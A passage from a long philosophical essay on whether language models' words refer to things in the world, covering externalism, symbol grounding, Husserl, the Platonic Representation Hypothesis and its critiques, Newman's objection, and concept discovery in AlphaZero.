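Putnam's Twin Earth applies the idea to "water":

1. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps isn't H₂O but another substance, XYZ. People there call it "water".
2. Take a time before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry. Speakers on both planets then had the same beliefs about what they called water.
3. Our "water" referred to H₂O even then, because chemists later discovered what water was and didn't change the word's meaning. For the same reason, theirs referred to XYZ.
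4. So the speakers' beliefs didn't settle what the word referred to. It also mattered which liquid each community had been using the word for.

Speakers also rely on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and says, "This is a beech", she is wrong. Her word "beech" must therefore refer to beeches, even though she knows nothing that distinguishes them from elms.

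Suppose engineers on Twin Earth train a language model on text that matches ours letter for letter. Their model and ours could have exactly the same weights, yet on this view "water" would refer to H₂O in our model's answers and to XYZ in theirs. So we can't find out what a model's words refer to by examining only the model.

### Whether a model belongs to our linguistic community

Mandelkern and Linzen apply externalism to language models roughly as follows:

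1. A speaker's word can refer to something she has never experienced, can't recognise and has false beliefs about.
2. It refers to that thing because she belongs to a community whose use of the word goes back to it.
3. The text that models learn from consists of words with histories of this kind.
4. So if a model belongs to our linguistic community, its word "water" refers to water.

They don't claim to have proved that models belong to a linguistic community. Their main evidence is that people can talk with models much as they talk with one another. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that fluent language gives a strong impression of a mind, whether or not there is one. Belonging to a linguistic community may not require much of a mind, but the warning shows that we need to know what it does require.

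Learning a word from people who use it isn't enough to refer to what they refer to. A parrot might learn to say "water" in a café, from people who use the word for water, and we still wouldn't count it as a speaker of English. Among other things, it doesn't grasp what follows from what it says. We expect someone who says "This is water" to agree that it is a liquid. Language models do well at such inferences because they learn the connections between words from text.

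The parrot also seems to lack the right intentions. We might require a speaker to intend, at least implicitly, to use a word as her community does. A small child presumably meets this condition, though she couldn't explain it. We can't instead require a speaker to intend to refer to whatever fits her beliefs, because Luke would fail that test. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models intend to use words as their community does. Some philosophers think that intending something requires consciousness or goals of one's own, and deny that models have either. Others point out that a model may need to work out what writers intend to predict what they will write. But a model could know what writers intend without intending it itself, just as a historian can know Napoleon's intentions without sharing them.

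Some people who think models' words refer do not accept this account. Cappelen and Dever think the standard externalist theories are based too closely on human beings and need changing before they fit AI, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen think the theories may fit as they are. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald deny that models belong to our linguistic community. They argue that models' words refer anyway, because the models' output depends on whether the text they learned from was intelligible.

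### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. Two English speakers on neighbouring desert islands exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering both islanders itself.

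Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually give itself away. If one islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus wouldn't know what to say, because it had never come across a coconut. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in a 2025 revision of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that language models often give plausible answers to questions like this. So the prediction looks wrong, and an octopus as clever as the story supposes should do even better.

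Even if the prediction is wrong and the octopus never makes a mistake, its "coconut" may still seem to be a signal that people interpret, with no connection to coconuts. But as Mandelkern and Linzen note, Bender and Koller mainly ask whether a system could *learn* how words are related to things. A word can be related to a thing in this way even if its user has learned little about the relation, as "Peano" is when Luke uses it. The octopus's signals also have a history that leads back, through the islanders, to coconuts.

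Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a human in a position like a language model's. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. In time he learns to send messages like "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably say that he has joined our linguistic community and that his words refer to things outside the chamber.

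Izzy and the octopus have much the same evidence about the world, so lack of contact with coconuts can't explain why we are inclined to judge them differently. Perhaps we assume that Izzy wants to get out, while the octopus only sends whatever usually comes next. If so, to decide whether their words refer, we also need to know what purpose the words, or the states that produce them, serve.

### States that carry information about water

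Coelho Mollo and Millière try to answer this for a model's internal states. They start from the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary can look up one string of characters and find others, but it seems she will never learn what any of them stands for. A language model seems to be in the same position, though it works with lists of numbers instead of characters.

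They answer with a theory of representation developed for animals. On this theory, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and evolution or learning preserved it for that reason. The second condition gives the state a function. Similarly, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood kept past animals alive, and a heart that stops pumping has failed. A frog's brain has states whose function is to help it catch flies. When the frog shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt, its brain has made a mistake, which would be impossible if its states had no function.

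A text-trained model can meet the first condition indirectly. People boiled water on mountains and wrote about it, and engineers trained the model on those accounts, so its states can carry information about water. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to our thoughts about enriched uranium, which are about uranium even though most of us have never been near any.

The second condition is harder to meet. During its main training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its success depends on what the text contains, not on what the world is like. A model trained only on chemistry books from before the discovery of oxygen would do best by writing confidently about phlogiston. Grindrod (2024) adds, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, that a model could learn to predict text in an invented language whose words referred to nothing. So predicting text well doesn't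 by itself give a state the function of tracking anything beyond text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on later training. Suppose engineers want a model to be more accurate:

1. They ask it whether water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and it produces one answer that says yes and another that says no.
2. Human judges choose the answer they think is true.
3. Training adjusts the model so that the chosen answer becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable.
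4. After many such questions, the states that remain are ones that helped the model give true answers. They helped because they carried information about things like water.

The model still produces one piece of text after another, but some of its states now have the function of tracking facts about the world.

But the judges can choose only the answer they *believe* is true. If they all thought that water boiled at a higher temperature on mountains, the same training would favour that answer. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that the model gets its connection to the world from these judges. He says the theory became credible when applied to animals that had to find food and escape danger. A frog that keeps mistaking dirt for flies goes hungry, but nothing similar happens to a model that is wrong about water.

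Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that people also learn from teachers. A pupil may remember that water is H₂O because her teacher ticked that answer, and we don't conclude that her belief is about ticks. But the pupil also drinks water, so the comparison doesn't fully answer Cojocariu. Training a robot avoids his objection more directly, because a gripper either lifts a cup or drops it, whatever anyone believes. In a 2026 summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe recent systems that learn from images, movements and the results of their actions.

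Grindrod has a different objection. He thinks it would be odd if a fairly small amount of extra training made the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing, because models such as GPT-3 already wrote impressively without it. According to the 2026 summary, later training has since become much more important to what models can do. In any case, how much work a step takes doesn't tell us how much it matters, just as the last few cuts in a key decide which door it opens even though most of the labour goes into making the blank.

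They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text is sometimes enough. Researchers have trained networks only to predict legal moves in a board game and found states inside them that recorded the positions of the pieces. Changing these states changed the networks' predicted moves. The networks presumably kept these states because reliably predicting legal moves requires keeping track of the board. This is good evidence about board games, where fixed rules determine the legal moves, but no such rules determine what people write about water.

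Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the summary, points out that engineers also choose the internal states of a simple automatic controller because those states guide successful behaviour. Few people think that a thermostat, for example, understands heat, but Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models understand anything either. In the published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they argue only that a model's states and outputs can be about the world whether or not anyone interprets them, even if the model has no body and has never processed an image. It may be acceptable to say that a thermostat has states about temperature in this modest sense, but that would also mean a state can be about water without anyone thinking about water.

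### Using a language that already has meaning

Grindrod thinks that because the question is whether models use language meaningfully, we should start with theories of language rather than search for meaning inside the model. When you say "water", you don't have to connect the word with water yourself, because earlier speakers have already done that.

One of his two theories comes from Gareth Evans, who also wrote about Molyneux's question. Evans doubted that a name keeps its reference simply by being passed along a chain of speakers, because names can change their reference by accident. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island, although he meant to use it as others did. If his intention had determined the reference, the name would still refer to the mainland.

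Evans thought that a community maintains a practice of using each name. Some people, whom he called producers, deal directly with the thing named and can correct or add to what others say about it. Consumers use the name without such contact. We are all consumers of the name "Aristotle", but we use it as fully as anyone did in ancient Athens.

Grindrod applies the distinction between producers and consumers to language models. People who boil water on mountains are producers, while a text-trained model can only be a consumer. It has stored much of what people say about water and can rephrase and expand on it. This accounts for the sceptic's feeling that something is missing, because a text-trained model can never check the word against the thing. But many people who have never boiled water on a mountain can still talk about doing so.

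Evans also required a speaker to show that she intends to take part in a particular practice, and Grindrod drops this requirement. It was useful because one name can belong to several things. If I call my dog Castro, my intention explains why "Castro is asleep" is about the dog and not the Cuban leader. Without intentions, something else has to settle which one a model's sentence is about. Grindrod mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events, such as how the conversation continues, can help settle this. But it seems strange that somebody's reply could turn a sentence about the dog into one about the politician.

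His other theory comes from the American philosopher Ruth Millikan, who compares words to inherited traits. People keep repeating "water" because it helps both speakers and hearers, for instance when one wants a drink and the other has a jug. This history gives the word its function, even when the speaker has nothing particular in mind. An ant's track lacks that function because the word's usefulness had nothing to do with the ant's path.

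According to Grindrod, a language model is unlike the ant because training made it sensitive to the circumstances in which people find a word useful. That sensitivity helps explain why the model produces "water" at one point and not another. He thinks a simple program that picks each word based only on the one before it isn't sensitive enough to how words are used to count. But a program could use the previous two words, or twenty, or a whole page, and it isn't clear at what point a word's function would start to explain the output. Grindrod admits that the function explains a model's words differently from ours, since we don't learn to speak by analysing a vast record of how people have talked.

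Both theories work best for sentences like the one about mountains, which depend little on context. They are harder to apply to "That water is boiling." A person can point to or look at one of two pans, but a text-trained model can't, so it is unclear what would make its "that" refer to the water in either. Grindrod thinks this problem needs much more work. He suggests that a speaker's intentions may be one way for words to get their meaning, and that models' words get theirs without it.

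### Whether a model performs acts of meaning

Husserl would object that these accounts all leave out someone who means something by the words. In the *Logical Investigations*, a sound or mark expresses something only through an act that gives it meaning. He asks us to imagine enjoying some figures as decoration and then suddenly realising that they are writing. The ink hasn't changed, but we now mean something by it. If a model performs no such acts, it doesn't intend water even emptily, as we do when we think of water without seeing it, so seeing water would have no intention to fulfil.

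Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, gives the example of asking whether a particular pot is full of water. A person can walk over and look, but a simple chatbot can't. Shanahan is discussing when it is appropriate to say that a system believes something, but looking into the pot could also give a person what Husserl calls fulfilment.

Shanahan says the gap narrows as systems gain images, tools and eventually robot bodies. A robot could look into the pot, find it empty and correct its earlier answer. Husserl would still ask whether the robot was aware that it was seeing the same thing it had been thinking of. A successful correction doesn't prove such awareness, but we also infer awareness in other people partly from what they say and do. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that when a system combines several models with memory and tools, we don't know which part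 would have the thought.

The objection seems right that performing well does not amount to meaning something. But it concerns whether the model refers to water, and the word "water" in the model's output may refer to water even if the model does not. Husserl himself gives reasons for separating the model's reference from the word's. In a late manuscript known as *The Origin of Geometry*, he explains that writing lets people communicate without speaking to each other. A geometry book keeps its sense while no one is reading it, and a reader can later make that sense evident to herself again.

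The book's author meant each sentence, whereas a model often produces sentences that nobody has written or thought. Still, Husserl holds that many acts can share a meaning, and truths about the angels' functions don't depend on anyone's thinking them. So a new sentence can have a meaning in English before anyone thinks it. The ants' sentence might then seem to have a meaning too, but anyone who reads their track as English is wrong about how it came to be there. The woman at the ski lodge isn't wrong about this, since the model's answer contains the word "water" because of how people have used it to talk about water.

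Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue instead that a model's words have meaning, but that they mean only other pieces of text. They reach this view by treating both words and what words stand for as experiences, and by leaving real referents out of their account of human meaning too. This makes it hard to explain how two people could talk about the same water, since neither has the other's experiences.

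### A model without a life-world

Late in his career Husserl described the life-world, the world of everyday experience before science measures it. In this world water quenches thirst and puts out fires. Durt (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Integration into the Human Lifeworld*, argues that AI differs from earlier technology because it processes aspects of this world that are meaningful to people, though it need not experience or understand them. He thinks that when a machine seems to understand a conversation, the person judging it has supplied the understanding.

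So Durt would say that the woman at the lodge understands the answer and the model doesn't, and he may well be right. But if she took "water" to mean whisky, she would be misreading the sentence. The word's reference therefore doesn't depend on how she interprets it, even if only she understands it.

*For a contextualist and content-related understanding of the difference* (Cibotaru, 2024) argues that human intelligence gets its context and conceptual content from a life-world. On this view, human and artificial intelligence could differ even if someone proved them the same in essence. If so, a model's concept of water would lack much that ours contains, such as what it is like to be thirsty. But this is a difference in meaning, and the object may still be the same, as with the two descriptions of Napoleon.

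Other phenomenologists, drawing on the Husserl scholar Robert Sokolowski, say that models lack thought directed at the world and at what is about to happen in it. Someone who puts a kettle on expects it to heat up, hiss and give off steam, and checks the plug if it stays cold. A text-trained model also makes predictions, but about the next word. Predicting that the word "boil" will follow "the water began to" is different from expecting water to boil, even if the prediction draws on a lot of information about kettles.

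Some critics support this objection by citing models' mistakes, such as losing track of objects or confidently saying something false. Such evidence quickly becomes outdated. In 2022 Durt wrote that AI had obvious trouble with reasoning and common sense, and four years later a model was producing the mathematics papers that OpenAI released. Other weaknesses have lasted longer, and Freire and colleagues cite evidence that models can become less accurate over long conversations. But mistakes are weak evidence about reference, because a model that says water boils at a higher temperature on mountains is still wrong about water, as Luke was about Peano.

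### Talking about what is absent

A person who has never left the coast can say that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and she is talking about water on mountains although she has none in view. Husserl called this empty intending and thought it was normal. He invites readers to open any book on an abstract subject and notice how little they picture as they read. Most of what we say about history, distant countries and other people's lives is also empty intending, and some of it will never be fulfilled.

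This answers the objection that the model's "water" can't refer to water because water has never been present to the model. It doesn't answer the objection about acts, because the woman on the coast means something by her sentence and so has a thought, even though it lacks fulfilment. The model has no less contact with its subject than many human speakers have, but that doesn't show that it has thoughts.

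The dependence claim is that a thinker can mean an object emptily only if the object could in principle be present to it. This concerns what a thinker can mean and leaves open what a word refers to. The claim may still distinguish the woman, who could take a pan up a mountain, from the text-trained model, which can't perceive water anywhere. But someone could accept it and still hold that "water" in the model's answer refers to water because of the word's history.

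The claim also fits poorly with Luke's case, because Peano died in 1932 and Luke can never meet him. A defender might say that Peano could have been present to Luke if Luke had lived earlier. But then she needs a reason not to count a camera for the model, just as she does if she counts new eyes for a blind person. She could say that a camera would turn the model into a different system, but this would have to be true of every change that let the model perceive water, and the dependence claim doesn't show that it is.

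The woman on the coast can check the model's answer by taking a thermometer up a mountain. Her observation will fulfil her own thought, whether or not the model had one. But she will be testing the model's sentence, which is false if the water there boils at 100°C.

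## Whether separately trained networks arrive at the same representation

A network trained only on text gets all its information about water from writing. Another network may be trained only on photographs, including a million pictures of lakes and kitchens with no accompanying text. If the two ended up organising things in the same way, we might conclude that both had learned about the same world.

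Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are already converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story about prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to be recovering the things that cast them.

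A network turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding, which we can picture as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. One network's numbers have no meaning in another network's space, so we compare the networks' similarity structures by checking whether items that are close together in one space are also close together in the other.

### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues think several pressures push networks toward the same representation. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations will work, because each task rules some out. Average brightness is enough to tell day from night, for example, but not to tell a lemon from a lime. Larger networks can form more kinds of representation, so they are more likely to reach the best one, if one exists. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, which should keep large ones from arriving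 at different complicated ones.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proves a result about a simplified world made of separate events, in which each kind of data records every event in its own way, without losing any or merging two. Suppose lemons appear in a tenth of all scenes, limes in a tenth, and both together in a twentieth. By chance, they would appear together in only a hundredth of scenes, so they occur together five times as often as expected. Certain networks learn to place items so that their closeness matches the logarithm of this ratio, which here is log 5, or about 1.6. The ratio is the same whether we count lemons and limes in photographs or in captions, so a network of this kind trained on either would arrive at the same similarity structure.

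Real data don't meet this condition. Huh and colleagues admit that language may be unable to convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that no photograph obviously expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that in such cases networks will agree only as far as their data overlap.

### Agreement about neighbours

Huh and colleagues measure agreement by listing each item's nearest neighbours in each network, calculating the share that appears on both lists, and averaging that share over all items. The invented example below uses five photographs and their captions, with two neighbours for each.

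| Item | Nearest in the image network | Nearest in the text network | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Lemon | Lime, tennis ball | Lime, frying pan | 0.5 |
| Lime | Lemon, tennis ball | Lemon, frying pan | 0.5 |
| Tennis ball | Lemon, lime | Tennis racket, lemon | 0.5 |
| Tennis racket | Frying pan, tennis ball | Tennis ball, frying pan | 1 |
| Frying pan | Tennis racket, tennis ball | Lemon, lime | 0 |

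The shares add up to 2.5, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.5. We would expect the same score from networks whose representations are unrelated, because each item has only four possible neighbours, so two lists of two drawn at random would have one item in common on average. In general, the score expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours and *n* items.

Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision networks on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, scoring each pair by the share of ten nearest neighbours they had in common. Chance would give about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to agree more with the vision networks, but the highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two matching neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks,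 those that could do more of 19 visual tasks also agreed more with one another.

### Translating without a dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested a stronger idea on networks that produce embeddings of text. Suppose you have a million points from one network and a million from another, computed from different texts, and nobody tells you how the two spaces correspond. Jha and colleagues trained a translator to work it out:

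1. The translator moves points from both networks into a common space, and from there into either network's own space.
2. A second network tries to tell translated points from genuine ones. Training adjusts the translator until the second network can hardly do so.
3. A point that goes into the other space and back has to end up near where it started.
4. The distances between points have to stay roughly the same after translation.

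Without steps 3 and 4, a translator could produce realistic points that stood for the wrong texts. When the researchers removed either step, the translator they tested almost never found the right match.

They then translated the embeddings of new texts and looked for the closest genuine embedding among 8,192. When the two networks came from different families, the closest embedding was the correct match between 82% and 100% of the time. Without translation, the results were no better than guessing. The translated embeddings also kept some of the texts' content. The researchers partly reconstructed a company's emails from some of them, and GPT-4o judged that up to 80% of the reconstructions leaked information.

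The translators did much worse on medical records, which are unlike the questions and Wikipedia passages they were trained on, scoring between 1% and 60% for the same pairs of networks. Scores ranged from 0% to 72% when one network was CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions. Training was also unreliable. Of 15 attempts with a pair of unrelated networks, each from a different random starting point, only three reached 80%. The main results come from the best of several attempts.

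Failed attempts don't show that no translation exists, since the training may have failed to find one. But apart from CLIP, all these networks had learned from text that people wrote. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks with the same kind of data and the same training objective, so their success doesn't show whether networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text arrive at the same representation.

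### Correcting for chance and adding more pictures

Chance can also make large networks look more alike than they are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, for measures that compare whole arrangements of points, the score expected by chance rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and more layers make a high score by chance more likely. Since larger networks usually have more layers and more dimensions, they could seem to converge even if they had nothing in common.

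Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions many times, so that the lemon might get the frying pan's, and computing the best score again each time. They then counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded what shuffling usually produced. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of whole arrangements, but stayed near 0.85 for agreement on neighbours. The networks matched on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours were. They therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge only on which items are near each other.

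A sample of 1,024 pictures is very small for measuring agreement about neighbours. If a collection contains only two cars, each network will probably make them neighbours because nothing else is closer. In a collection of millions, an image network may match a car with another photographed from the same angle, while a text network may match its caption with one about the same model of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.

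This is still far above chance, and picking the same ten items out of 15 million is a hard test. Two people, one sorting the photographs and the other the captions, might also do badly at it. But the test isn't impossible, since pairs of language models and pairs of vision networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead, so that the neighbourhood grew with the collection, agreement between images and text stayed stable. The networks seem to match in how they group pictures by kind, but not in which pictures of the same kind they place closest together.

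The original test also gave each picture only one caption, although a picture can fit many descriptions and a description can fit many pictures. Koepke and colleagues added more captions for each picture, or more pictures for each caption, and agreement fell again. They attribute this drop largely to a fault in the measure. If a photograph of a lemon has eleven near-copies, these fill its list of neighbours regardless of what the network has learned about lemons and limes.

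Captions may leave too much out, so the researchers gave the language models descriptions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose until the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words and then levelled off. On a measure that ranks all pairs of pictures by how far apart they are, it levelled off at 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision networks. Within single categories it reached 77% to 85%, which doesn't fully fit the idea that the networks differ mainly in fine detail.

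Newer language models have not clearly continued the trend either. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models. Among the recent ones, those that did better on questions about reasoning and general knowledge no longer agreed more with vision networks. The trend partly continued when performance was measured with two older language tests. The vision networks all came from one family, so language models might still agree more with better vision networks.

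### Two surveys of the same sky

Two astronomical surveys photographed the same part of the sky, so we know that their pictures show the same objects. Their instruments differed in sensitivity, resolution and the colours of light they let through. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) compares networks' embeddings of these objects before and after fitting a simple translation on pairs of embeddings known to come from the same object. Larger networks' embeddings matched better mainly after translation, which means that greater size made them easier to translate into one another more than it made them alike. Similarly, the newly sighted patients in India couldn't at first match a felt shape to a seen one but soon learned to.

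Given these results, it may be a mistake to ask for a single answer about convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the rival measures differ both in what they compare and in whether they compare neighbours or whole arrangements. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two networks share as the set of tests that both pass. Two road maps may show the same towns as neighbours but give different distances between them, and we would want to know both facts. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) finds some convergence among networks that predict how a scene will change, within limits set by how the networks are built.

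### Comparisons with brains

If there is one representation that suits the world best, animals might have reached it too. Huh and colleagues cite a 2014 report by Daniel Yamins and others that networks trained to recognise objects could predict activity in the higher visual areas of monkeys' brains. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) finds a strong similarity between how language models represent words and how people's brains respond to language. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a stricter test. If the hypothesis is right and brains share the representation, networks should become more like brains as they grow, learn more tasks and take in more kinds of data.

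Comparisons with monkeys are better evidence than comparisons with people. People wrote the text that language models learn from, so a likeness between people and models may come from the writing rather than from the world it describes. Monkeys wrote none of that text. But Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that a network with many dimensions can score well when researchers fit it to brain recordings, even if it isn't much like a brain. Huh and colleagues add that many engineers aim to build systems that perform as people do, which could produce some convergence by itself.

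### A structure that fits five socks

Suppose future networks agreed perfectly. We could still ask what their shared structure was a structure of. Bertrand Russell faced a similar question in 1927, when he held that physics gives us knowledge only of the world's structure. The mathematician Max Newman replied the following year that such knowledge amounts to very little, because we can find any structure in any collection that has enough things in it. His argument applies to the five items in the table:

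1. The text network places the five items at certain distances from one another.
2. Take five socks and pair each with one of the items.
3. Say that two socks are as "far apart" as the items they are paired with.
4. The socks now have exactly the same structure as the network's five points.

If we know only that the network's structure matches *some* relation among *some* things, we know only how many things there are. The proof about the simplified world has the same limitation. It works because relabelling the events leaves their probabilities unchanged, so any other events with the same probabilities would produce the same structure.

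Hilary Putnam later made a similar argument about language. Suppose "Paris" referred to Rome and "Rome" to Paris, and "is the capital of France" applied to a city if the city it was swapped with is the capital of France. "Paris is the capital of France" would still be true, because it would be about Rome, which was swapped with the French capital. If we adjust every other word in the same way, every true sentence stays true and every false one stays false. So a complete list of true sentences wouldn't by itself settle what their words refer to.

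### Four cups of water

Both arguments rely on artificial relations, such as the "distance" between socks. But structure can fail to determine which objects are meant even if we allow only ordinary relations. Suppose there are four cups of water at 10, 20, 30 and 40°C, and someone who knows no English has to match them to the words "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot". She knows only that each word is 10 degrees away from the next. Two of the 24 possible matchings fit what she knows, the correct one and its reverse.

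| Word | Correct matching | Reversed matching |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cold | 10°C | 40°C |
| Cool | 20°C | 30°C |
| Warm | 30°C | 20°C |
| Hot | 40°C | 10°C |

One more item can remove the ambiguity. If we add a cup at 90°C and the word "scalding", five steps beyond "hot", then "scalding" must match the new cup, and this determines the other matches. Real structures contain thousands of items and are rarely symmetrical. Jha and colleagues' results support this, because when their translators worked, the arrangement of the points was enough to match nearly every text correctly.

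This is a good reply to the problem of the cups, but it doesn't answer Newman or Putnam, because we can give five socks a lopsided structure as easily as a symmetrical one. Jha and colleagues also matched the points of one network with the points of another, not with things in the world.

### What connects a structure with its objects

*Structural Similarities* replies that Newman's objection works only against someone who claims merely that some relation exists. The claim that the network's distances match how people's brains respond to the same words could easily be false, so the socks example doesn't count against it. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II* (2013) shows that something similar holds for scientific theories. A theory reduced to its structure must still get the observed facts right, and only what it says about unobserved things is reduced to a claim about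 how many there are.

Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, separates two versions of Russell's view. In the first, we know only how many things there are. In the second, we know how things are related but not which things they are, which is roughly the situation of the woman with the cups. Lutz says this knowledge is far from trivial, and the woman has in fact ruled out 22 of the 24 matchings. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, also denies that structural knowledge is trivial and suggests it may be the most we can hope for.

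Other replies to Newman bring in something besides structure. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, mentions a common complaint that replies to Newman "give up the spirit" of the view he attacked. This complaint matters to someone defending Russell, but it matters less for networks because nobody has to show that structure alone connects them with the world.

Causal contact is the obvious thing to add. The photograph has a yellow patch because a lemon was in front of the camera, so the image network's point for that photograph traces back to a lemon and not to a sock. A text-trained model is connected to lemons less directly, through the people who wrote about them. Contact would also help with the cups, because the woman could watch which water people call "cold". Russell seems to have wanted something similar. As philosophers usually read his April 1928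 letter to Newman, he conceded that he had never meant structure to be all we know, since he had assumed that the physical world was continuous with our perceptions. But the text is disputed, and Landini argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that a crucial "not" is missing from it.

Putnam answered that "cause" is one more word that we can reinterpret like the rest. David Lewis replied in 1984 that this misunderstands the proposal. If causation settles what our words refer to, it does so whether or not we have a word for it. A lemon can cause a photograph even in a world without language. Lewis seems right, but causation leaves some choices open. The photograph also depends on the light, the camera and the lemon's skin, so we need a reason to say that the network's point stands for the lemon rather than for one of these.

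*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the convergence hypothesis needs an account of what gives a representation its content, because without one, agreement between networks may be partly spurious correlation. It recommends looking at the tasks that a representation serves. For instance, if a robot uses the network to pick lemons and its gripper closes on a lime, we have some reason to say that the network mistook the lime for a lemon.

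*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises a different objection, that what Huh and colleagues describe isn't a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it. Huh and colleagues could answer that maps of a coast become more alike as they become more accurate, even though the coast isn't a map, but that answer assumes that the maps already depict the same coast.

### The same lemon in pictures and in words

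If image and text networks ever came to agree on every neighbour, the best explanation would probably be that the same lemons, limes and frying pans had shaped both the photographs and the writing. This agreement would then be good evidence that the networks had common objects. But like the bee experiment, the comparison assumes a common object from the start, because someone has to match each caption to a photograph before anyone can calculate a score.

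A perfect score still wouldn't show that the networks had access to lemons in the same way. In a similarity structure, a lemon is only a point at certain distances from other points, and the measure doesn't depend on whether that point came from pixels or letters. In Husserl's example, a man thinks of his inkpot and then sees it in the drawer. The inkpot may be just as similar to a pen, and just as different from a lemon, in his thought as in his perception. Comparing neighbours would then show no difference between the two, even though the thought is an empty intending and the perception fulfils it.

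At the end of the *Prolegomena*, Husserl describes a mathematics that studies the forms of possible theories and leaves their objects undetermined except for the relations between them. The same form may fit both points in space, which we can picture, and triples of numbers, which we can only think about. On his view, these are different kinds of object and so have different kinds of evidence, even though the form does not distinguish them.

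Differences in how two networks represent things don't show that they represent different objects either. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models have different *Umwelten*, biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it, such as the tick's world of warmth. The term is a reasonable description of how differently the networks arrange things. But when one network groups a car with others photographed from the same angle, and the other groups it with cars of the same model, both may still be representing the same car.

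## Concepts that machines may have and humans lack

A network that groups photographs of cars by camera angle does something people rarely do, but we understand the grouping as soon as someone describes it. Another network might sort things in a way that no human description fits, in which case we would lack a way of thinking about something.

Chess is a good place to look for such concepts, because players have written down what they know about it for centuries and programs have long been stronger than any human. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found many strong correspondences between its internal states and the concepts human players use. So people and AlphaZero seem to have independently learned many of the same things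 about chess.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in deeper layers, which they describe as drifting toward "alien representations". But the deeper layers may simply have discarded information that the network no longer needed to choose a move, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that they contain non-human concepts.

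### A chess idea as a direction in a network

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find chess ideas that AlphaZero has and people don't. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, something useful for a task that one player can pass on to another. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's activations, so that we can score a position by how far it lies in that direction. They found the directions like this:

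1. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations from a position. The researchers take the one it rates highest and some that it rates clearly lower.
2. They record the network's activations after each move in these continuations.
3. They look for a direction in which the best continuation scores higher than the others at every step. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they look for a direction in which it scores lower.
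4. Many directions may pass this test, so they choose one that relies on as few activations as possible.

Suppose there were only three activations, with values (4, 7, 2) in the best continuation and (5, 3, 2) in a worse one. We score each continuation by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. The direction (0, 1, 0) gives scores of 7 and 3, so it passes. The direction (1, 2, 0) gives 18 and 11 and also passes, but it uses a second activation unnecessarily. The layers the researchers searched have 16,384 activations each.

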